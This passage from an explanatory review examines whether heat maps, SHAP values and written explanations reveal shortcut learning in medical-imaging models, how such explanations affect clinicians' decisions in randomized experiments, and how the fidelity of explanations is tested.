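A user who suspects the tag can see it highlighted on tagged images, but the maps also tended to highlight it for a network that ignores it, so the highlight does not show whether a network uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user who sees only untagged images gets no clear warning. Yet for three of the four methods, the two networks' maps differed considerably on those images, and the researchers themselves call similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak. But a hospital usually has only one network and cannot know what its heat maps would look like without the shortcut. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even when the user knew what to look for.

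In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut were:

| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
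|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a network depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes. Only participants who saw these scores and knew about the shortcuts rejected the faulty classifier. Heat maps raised some doubt, but not enough for participants to reject it. The participants were judging images of dogs. A radiologist would do better if the shortcut were a hospital tag, which is obviously unrelated to bone growth, but would probably lose that advantage if it were a subtle blur.

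### The watermark that lights up anyway

The false alarms on tagged images suggest that heat maps may highlight a tag simply because it stands out. Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained some networks with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some with the watermark on half of each, and some with no watermarks. The AUCs confirm that only the first group relied on the watermark to tell the animals apart.

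| Training images | Tested with watermark linked to dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The team then made two versions of each test photograph, with and without the watermark, and explained every network's predictions with five attribution methods. For each heat map they calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area,

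$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average importance per pixel in the watermarked area}}{\text{average importance per pixel in the whole image}}.$$

In all three settings, this ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. If heat maps showed what a network had learned, the ratio should have been high for the networks that relied on the watermark and lower for the others. It should also have been high for the networks that relied on the watermark when it was missing, because a missing watermark suggests a cat.

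Whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been linked to dogs or spread evenly in training explained only 2–3%. The training setting explained more, 8–31%, when the comparison also included networks trained without watermarks, because those networks' maps gave the watermark the most importance, even though those networks could not have learned anything from it.

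A network trained on evenly spread watermarks might use them as suppressors, subtracting the watermark from the picture underneath. If so, attributing some importance to the watermark would be correct. This cannot explain the results for networks that had not been trained on watermarked images. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also picked out the watermark.

Brightness also seems to affect the heat maps. The researchers reversed the coding of the images, so that dark pixels had high numbers, and retrained the networks. The images contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. As in the creatinine example, methods related to SHAP compare each value with a reference, and if that reference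 is zero, pixels with high numbers tend to receive more credit.

These results change how we should interpret some well-known successes of heat maps. In 2019, researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a network that distinguished horses from cars, and the heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the researchers were right to suspect a shortcut. But when Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings, it also highlighted watermarks that were unrelated to the class. The heat map was a good reason to investigate, but other evidence is needed to show that a network uses a shortcut.

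Side markers are bright and have sharp edges, so a heat map might highlight them whether or not the network used them. The COVID-19 study is more convincing because DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers between positive and negative images and found that the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed accordingly. The same caution applies to heat maps that look right. Brain lesions on MRI and cancer cells on a slide often stand out from the tissue around them, so a map may highlight them even if the network did not rely on them.

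The main limitations are that the images were photographs of cats and dogs, and that the researchers tested only one type of network with default settings. They did not test Grad-CAM or LIME. They also ignored whether each attribution was positive or negative, which could have hidden some differences between the networks. Still, Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms on hand and knee X-rays, so the problem is not confined to animal photographs.

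### Traces that have no location

A heat map can mark a tag because it occupies one place, whereas scanner noise, sharpness and contrast are present throughout the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, their network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions alone, on average.

A heat map can hide a scanner cue that is spread across the whole image. In an invented example, a network gives an image a pneumonia score of 10 points. Of these, 6 come from a cloudy patch in the lung that covers four cells of a 14-by-14 grid, and 4 come from scanner noise spread evenly over all 196 cells. The noise adds only 4/196, or about 0.02, to each cell, whereas each cloudy cell receives about 1.52 in total. The map shows a bright patch in the lung and almost nothing elsewhere, although the noise contributed 40% of the score. Even if the noise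 contributed 9 of the 10 points, the cloudy cells would still be about six times as bright as the rest.

A heat map shows where in an image a network found its evidence, but not what that evidence was. If a network picked up scanner noise in the texture of the lungs, the map would highlight the lungs, and a radiologist would see no reason to doubt it.

Such cues can strongly affect a network's predictions. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish younger from older people on brain MRI slices from two large studies, one German and one British. They selected the training data so that 90% of the younger people came from one study and 90% of the older people from the other, with the sexes split in the same way. The network correctly classified 96.3% of new people selected in this way, but only 27.2% when the team reversed the associations, far below the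 50% expected from guessing.

When a heat map cannot locate a shortcut, developers can test the data instead of the explanation. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, the shortcut is available to any model trained on them. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method identifies shortcuts a model could exploit, but not whether a particular model does.

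### Comparing heat maps between networks

In the watermark experiment, the watermark received slightly more importance in networks that relied on it than in those trained on evenly spread watermarks. The difference was too small to see in a single image but was consistent across thousands. Comparing networks over a whole dataset might therefore reveal a reliance on the watermark that a person looking at one heat map would miss.

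OSCAR, from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, makes such a comparison. It needs the network under audit and two others: a reference network, which learns the same diagnosis from data balanced for the suspected attribute, and an attribute network, which predicts the attribute itself, such as the patient's sex. The procedure is roughly as follows:

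1. Make a heat map for every test image with each of the three networks.
2. Divide the images into regions, using a grid, visible edges or an anatomical atlas, and rank the regions of each heat map by average importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Calculate how far the audited network's ranking agrees with the attribute network's, after removing what each shares with the reference network.

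The last step is a partial correlation. If $r_{AS}$ is the correlation between the rankings of the audited and attribute networks, and $r_{AR}$ and $r_{SR}$ are their correlations with the reference network, it equals

$$\rho=\frac{r_{AS}-r_{AR}\,r_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AR}^2)(1-r_{SR}^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r_{AS}$ is 0.6. If both networks also correlate at 0.7 with the reference, $\rho$ is only 0.22, because most of the agreement is common to all three. If they correlate with it at 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.58. This step should also remove some of the effect of bright or sharp-edged objects, since all three networks process the same test images.

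Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Nearly all the training images with fluid came from women, and nearly all those without it came from men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions, and fell to about zero when counterexamples made up 40% of the training data. The regions responsible were scattered over the image, possibly because breast tissue casts a shadow across much of the chest. A network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease on similarly skewed brain scans had a partial correlation of 0.89.

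They also tested whether a patient's sex could be read from the networks' internal features. For one type of network, the AUC was 0.924 after skewed training on the X-rays and 0.909 after balanced training, so the features encoded sex even in networks for which it was much less useful for their predictions. Similarly, a network's ability to recognise a hospital does not prove that its diagnoses depend on the hospital.

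OSCAR cannot find a shortcut that nobody suspects, because the auditor must choose an attribute and have labels for it. It also needs roughly aligned images and enough data to train a balanced reference network. Such a network could not be trained on the early COVID-19 datasets, in which one source had no positive cases. The published tests used only sex or gender as the attribute, so it is not yet clear how well the method detects hospital or scanner shortcuts. Its significance test shuffles regions as if neighbouring regions were independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

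### Looking for the shortcut inside the network

Researchers can also look for the part of a network that responds to a trace. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, divide a picture into patches and use components called attention heads to weight and combine information from them. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of one such network on 200 chest X-rays. One head stood out from the rest, putting 34.6% of its attention on a single patch containing text in the top-left corner of an X-ray. In 62% of the images, it gave that corner at least twice as much attention as the centre.

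To test whether the text caused this, they replaced the corner with texture resembling the surrounding image. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the affected images and hardly changed in the others. They found similar heads in two other transformers. The behaviour also persisted in 98.4% of the affected images after they trained the whole network further on chest X-rays, though on only 200 images.

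It is less clear that the head implements a shortcut. The researchers found it in a network trained on everyday photographs, which could not have learned to associate a hospital's text with a disease. The head seems to respond to strong local contrast, which text in the corner of an X-ray has.

When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, 5% of the predictions changed, but predictions for the affected images changed no more often than the others. Disabling three suspicious heads changed 10%, again with no difference between the groups. They conclude that the network stores the information about the text in many places, so removing a few heads has no specific effect. A simpler explanation is that the text did not influence the diagnoses. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but changing the text and recording whether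 the diagnosis changes would do so.

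## How explanations affect clinicians' decisions

Developers add explanations so that clinicians will accept good predictions and reject bad ones. In experiments, explanations often make people more likely to follow a model, which helps when the model is right. There is much less evidence that they help clinicians notice when it is wrong.

### The reader supplies the reason

Suppose a network predicts pneumonia and its heat map highlights the lower right lung. A radiologist who sees a cloudy patch there will naturally assume that the network detected the patch. But the map shows only where the network responded, so the radiologist has supplied the reason they would have given for their own diagnosis.

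Similarly, readers add their own interpretations to SHAP values. A bar for blood urea nitrogen suggests failing kidneys, but in the pneumonia records the value partly reflected whether a doctor had ordered the test. Readers may also favor reasons that fit what they already believe. When Wysocki and colleagues (2022) evaluated explanations with healthcare professionals, a significant number of participants showed negative effects associated with confirmation bias.

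Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that the failures of current explanation methods cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They want hospitals to rely instead on rigorous validation, which means testing a model on new patients from the same hospital and from others. They also caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that many devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration use models that nobody can interpret directly, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones.

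Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Similarly, a clinician who knows that a model is right for 90% of similar patients has a reason to follow it, even without a heat map.

The asthma rule is the obvious counterexample. A pneumonia model that had learned it would probably pass validation at any hospital that sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but would be dangerous as a guide to admission. However, researchers found the rule by inspecting a whole model before anyone used it. That supports inspecting models during development, which is compatible with what Ghassemi and colleagues say about individual patients. Experiments can test whether a clinician could find a similar fault from the explanation of one prediction.

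### Biased models, with and without heat maps

The most direct test is a randomized trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read short case descriptions, or vignettes, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The main outcome was accuracy, the share of these judgements that were correct.

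Each participant was due to see nine vignettes: two without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density. An explanation should be most useful in a case like this, because the map showed what the model was using and any clinician could see that those signs were irrelevant to pneumonia.

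Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The heat maps could therefore have slightly worsened the loss of accuracy caused by the biased models, or removed nearly two-thirds of it, so the trial does not show that they had no effect. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

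For the standard model, heat maps seem to have added 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.

To reject the biased predictions, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Similarly, participants in the previous section's dog-breed experiment rejected the faulty classifier only if they knew about shortcuts.

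### Following more advice, right or wrong

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which heat maps helped radiologists check chest X-rays for lung lesions. The 113 US radiologists were given 50 X-rays, seven of which had a lesion. All of them saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

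Both groups caught 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from X-rays without lesions. Based on the averages, radiologists must have correctly called about 77% of those X-rays clear, up from about 68%. This gain is useful because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

With heat maps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, up from 72.4%, but they did not become better at catching its mistakes. They overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, down from 57.7%. The comparison for wrong predictions is imprecise because the AI's reported scores imply that it was wrong on just five X-rays.

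In a parallel experiment, 48 workers at an electronics factory checked circuit boards for defects. Heat maps increased the share of wrong predictions that workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%, probably because a worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist may still not know whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion.

Another randomized experiment compared two ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays among 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. One group saw a box drawn around the suspicious area, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Each physician was assigned eight X-rays to read, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. The main outcomes were accuracy and the time spent considering the advice.

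| Explanation | Accuracy, correct advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Average time, correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19 seconds |
| Typical X-ray | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23 seconds |

Boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and the experiment had too few such cases to tell. Boxes also made physicians agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Physicians did not rate the advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the influence.

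One X-ray showed a dislocated joint near the collarbone. All 75 physicians who received the correct diagnosis and a box on the image diagnosed it correctly, compared with three of the 23 who received a wrong diagnosis and a box.

This experiment used no AI model. Radiologists prepared the advice, drew the boxes and chose the comparison images, so the explanations could be plausible but could not reflect how a model reached its advice. The confidence attributed to the AI was a random number between 65% and 94%. Even so, boxes helped non-radiologists only when that number was high, and radiologists only when it was low. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

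### Explanations in words

Language models can now write fluent explanations for a diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such text with older kinds of explanation. The final version appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles in 12 photographs were melanomas, once with AI and once without. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, they saw nothing else, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The outcome was accuracy, which rose from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. These are the changes in percentage points:

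| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. In every row, the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. This suggests that the explanations changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at judging when to follow it.

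Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Let $p$ be the share of photographs it gets right. Compared with a bare prediction, a written explanation adds 4.8 points to accuracy on those photographs and takes away 6.5 on the others, so its net effect is

$$4.8\,p-6.5\,(1-p).$$

This is positive if $p$ is above about 0.58. In the experiment $p$ was 0.83, and accuracy was 2.9 points higher with the written explanations. If the model relied on a shortcut and was right for only 40% of patients at a new hospital, and people reacted to it in the same way, the bare prediction would lower accuracy by 5.3 points and the written explanation would lower it by another 2.0. The calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, which they are not.

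GPT-4V was used to justify another model's predictions. In one case, that model misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's justification was that the mole's two halves did not match. This reason sounded medical and was partly visible in the image, but nothing connected it to how the other model had reached its prediction.

The second experiment asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs without a list of options. Their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them by letting them check an explanation against what they already knew.

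That is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Wrong advice could lower the accuracy of lay people, who started at about 70%, much more than that of physicians who started at 11.5%.

Medical students did the same difficult task, and more of them counted as "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This is evidence that expertise matters, but someone can meet that definition without following the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would have a 78% chance of being wrong on both of two cases that the AI got wrong. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with.

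Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction. Their accuracy rose 8.1 points less with written explanations than with predictions alone, but the confidence interval includes no difference (from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more). Written explanations may have helped in another way, since physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

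*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists benefited from written reasoning. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

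| Format | Accuracy of the advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 |

The step-by-step format also came with the most accurate advice, which may partly explain its lead. Spitzer and colleagues found that the format kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when they compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, and radiologists with the list did about as well (95.8% against 94.0%). They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could make the most difference.

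The paper also reports how often radiologists agreed with the AI, and suggests that step-by-step reasoning helps them spot its errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 80.0% of the time with the list of five options, 30.6% with the plain diagnosis and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning. The list looks risky, perhaps because five options make it seem complete. But radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. With step-by-step reasoning, they also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), so they may not have been checking the reasoning closely.

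### Acceptance and trust

Some studies measure whether clinicians accept advice, which is easier than measuring whether they were right to accept it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared three displays: a result alone, a result with a SHAP plot, and a result with both a SHAP plot and a clinical interpretation. Clinicians accepted the advice most when the display included the clinical interpretation. The displays' usability scores were 60.3, 68.5 and 72.7 out of 100, respectively.

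The study used a measure called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends six, and the doctor settles on five. The weight is 3/4 because the doctor moved three of the four units toward the recommendation. It would be the same whether the patient needed six units or two, so a higher average weight does not show that decisions improved. The clinical interpretation always appeared with the SHAP plot, so the comparison also cannot show whether the plot added anything to the text.

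Part of the effect may come from presenting the explanation in words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method, using members of the public and medical students as participants. They said they understood and trusted the simpler method more, but this seemed to be mainly because they preferred text to charts.

Studies of whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI have had mixed results. Of the seven medical imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), four linked explanations with more trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Trust may depend partly on how plausible an explanation seems. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its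 reasons overlapped with their own (correlation 0.087). The same tendency would increase their trust in a model that gives familiar reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

### Why the results differ

The measured effect of explanations depends heavily on how much of the advice in an experiment is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so an explanation that made people agree more often could only help. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, one prediction in ten was wrong. In the JAMA trial, half the AI vignettes used a biased model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that such a mixture could make participants distrust the good explanations, which would make heat maps look less useful than they are.

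The type of explanation determines what a clinician can check. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type let radiologists verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but not evaluate how the system had turned those lesions into a stage. Similarly, a box around a suspected fracture lets a radiologist look for the fracture, but not check whether the model detected it.

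Expertise helps when clinicians can judge the medical claim without the AI, but it may not help them recognize that a model is using a shortcut. The participants in the JAMA study treated hospital patients and knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but most did not know that a model could be biased in this way. A radiologist who doesn't know that models can rely on differences between scanners may likewise miss that shortcut.

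The timing of AI advice may matter too. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's advice before they had made their own diagnosis, the share of deferential physicians rose by up to 19 points, with the largest increase for written explanations, but the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. They recommend asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little effect. These findings are compatible because people probably follow early advice more, and whether that improves accuracy depends on the quality of the advice.

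### From vignettes to practice

In a vignette study, every participant assesses the same patient and the correct answer is known, so their decisions can be compared fairly. But vignettes also remove much of what clinicians use to catch mistakes. In hospital, a doctor who doubts a prediction can examine the patient again, order another scan, ask a colleague or wait a few hours. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had only a photograph, without the patient's age or history. Vignettes may therefore exaggerate the harm from wrong advice.

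These experiments could also understate it. Participants know they are being studied and have only a few cases to read, whereas someone who has seen a model get hundreds of patients right may stop looking at the explanations. But long experience could also teach clinicians where a model tends to fail. Experiments with 8 to 50 cases in one sitting cannot show which happens, and none of those described here measured whether patients did better.

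*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) used a more realistic setting. Intensive care physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, examined a mannequin, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. An AI gave them recommendations, some of which were unsafe. The physicians looked at the unsafe recommendations significantly longer than at the safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with how much they had looked at them.

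## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Nobody can tell whether a heat map matches the model just by looking at it, so developers need to test it. Researchers mainly use five kinds of test, but an explanation that does not match the model can pass any one of them.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

The most common test is the pixel flipping described earlier, in which testers remove the top-ranked features in order and record how far the model's score falls. For example, if a model computes $f=3x_1+2x_2+x_3$, all three features equal 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0, then a correct ranking makes the score fall from 6 to 3, then 1, then 0. The reverse order makes it fall from 6 to 5, then 3, then 0. The faster fall leaves a smaller area under the curve, which counts as a better result. The insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features in order of importance,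 so a good explanation makes the score rise quickly. Testers usually compare the result with that of a random order.

For images, the gain over a random order can be small. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran the insertion test on a positive control, DenseNet, a convolutional network trained on chest X-rays. The area under the curve was 0.690 with DenseNet's heat maps and 0.666 with a random order, which they count as a pass. They also tested five vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. The gap for these models was at most 0.024 in either direction, which they count as a failure. DenseNet's gap was also only 0.024, though it was statistically significant. A test on which the positive control gains so little is a poor way to rank explanations.

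A more basic problem is that the altered inputs are unnatural. A chest X-ray with grey squares in it is unlike anything in the network's training data. The score may fall because a square hid the pneumonia, or because the network responds oddly to squares. The choice of fill also matters, because air looks black on an X-ray and a black patch at the edge of a lung could resemble a collapsed lung.

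Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, the gaps alone should not cause errors. Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

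However, retraining tests a different model from the one being explained. The kidney model from earlier outputs creatinine and ignores cystatin C, a marker that has a correlation of 0.8 with creatinine. A correct explanation ranks creatinine first. If we delete creatinine without retraining, the output becomes the same for everyone. If we retrain, the new model can use cystatin C to recover 64% of the variation in creatinine ($0.8^2$), so the correct explanation looks much weaker than it is. In images, if the explanations mostly credit the heart in one class and the lungs in the other, the retrained network can also identify the class from the position of the missing pixels.

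Deletion without retraining is therefore the better test of fidelity, and deletion with retraining is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to stop collecting a measurement. Neither version shows that a feature is related to the disease, because removing a suppressor also makes a model worse.

### Randomising the network's weights

Some heat maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). This destroys what the network learned, so its heat maps should change.

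Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. Guided backpropagation maps trace the outlines of objects sharply, so they can look convincing even when the network can no longer classify anything. In the later experiment with tagged hand X-rays, guided backpropagation likewise produced much the same maps for a network that relied on a shortcut as for one that did not.

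A map only has to change with the model's weights to pass the test. Reversing the sign of every value in a correct map would make it wrong about every feature, but it would still pass. Plain gradients also pass, yet in the hand X-rays they tended to highlight the tag even though the network ignored it.

A method can also seem to fail because of how its map is drawn. Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so in a linear model the attribution is $w_jx_j$. If the software draws only the absolute value, a bright side marker will usually stay bright however the weights change. The map looks the same to a person, even though the signs and ranking of the pixels have changed. Comparing the signed values numerically is safer.

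### Planting the answer in synthetic data

In a real X-ray, nobody knows exactly which pixels a network should use, but researchers can generate images in which they do know. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. There were four tasks, each with 40,000 images:

- In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
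- In another, the shapes are in the same places but multiply the background instead of adding to it.
- In a third, the shapes move around and rotate.
- In the last, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted from it) or opposite signs.

The researchers trained three kinds of model, explained only images that the models classified correctly, and compared 16 explanation methods. One of their scores is the share of an explanation's total importance that falls on the relevant pixels:

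$$\text{importance mass accuracy}=\frac{\text{importance on relevant pixels}}{\text{importance on all pixels}}.$$

A perfect map scores 1. Together, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, ignoring their blurred edges, so a map that spreads importance evenly would score 0.125 when both shapes count as relevant.

They also scored maps made without any model, including those from two edge detectors. One of these, a Laplace filter, beat nearly all the explanation methods on two of the four tasks with smooth backgrounds. Smoothing the background makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels beside a shape become suppressors for the noise on the shape. Most methods did worse on smooth backgrounds than on backgrounds where the noise was unrelated from pixel to pixel. No method was best overall, and models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different maps.

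An explanation can describe the model accurately and still score low on these images. Clark and colleagues define the correct answer by how they generated the images, but a model that subtracts background noise uses the background, so a faithful map would show this and score lower. The test therefore suits a researcher who wants to know whether credited features are related to the outcome, though the result depends on how "related" is defined. In the last task, neither shape predicts the class by itself, so both would get zero credit under the statistical association property from the section on suppressors, but both count as relevant in the benchmark.

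### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

For real images, researchers often ask radiologists to outline the disease and measure how well the heat map matches. If $H$ is the highlighted area and $R$ is the radiologist's outline, a common score is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap R|}{|H\cup R|}.$$

A more lenient measure, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the brightest point of the map falls inside the outline.

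Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten conditions in chest X-rays. The methods consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-led the study, concluded that such maps were not reliable enough to validate a model's decisions about individual patients.

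Saliency maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline of the finding for 57.5% of 520 findings with a DenseNet and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point had a hit rate of 88.8%. The results also depend on the disease. The DenseNet's hit rate for an enlarged heart reached 96.4% at one hospital, but the heart is a large target that is always in roughly the same place. *XBench* (2025), which scores seven vision-language models by overlap, found the lowest scores for small lesions.

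These scores do not show that the heat maps are unfaithful. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's side marker, a faithful map highlights the marker and scores zero, while an unfaithful map that happens to highlight the lungs scores better. A high score usually requires both a network that uses the lesion and a map that shows this, so we cannot tell from a low score which is missing. The radiologist's outline records where a clinician expects to find the evidence, so overlap measures plausibility at least as much as fidelity.

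Harrison.ai, which develops radiology models, objects to overlap for another reason. Its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that a model can attend to the right region without tracing the lesion's exact boundary. This is a fair objection to IoU but a much weaker one to the hit rate, which needs only one point inside the outline.

### Where the disease usually is

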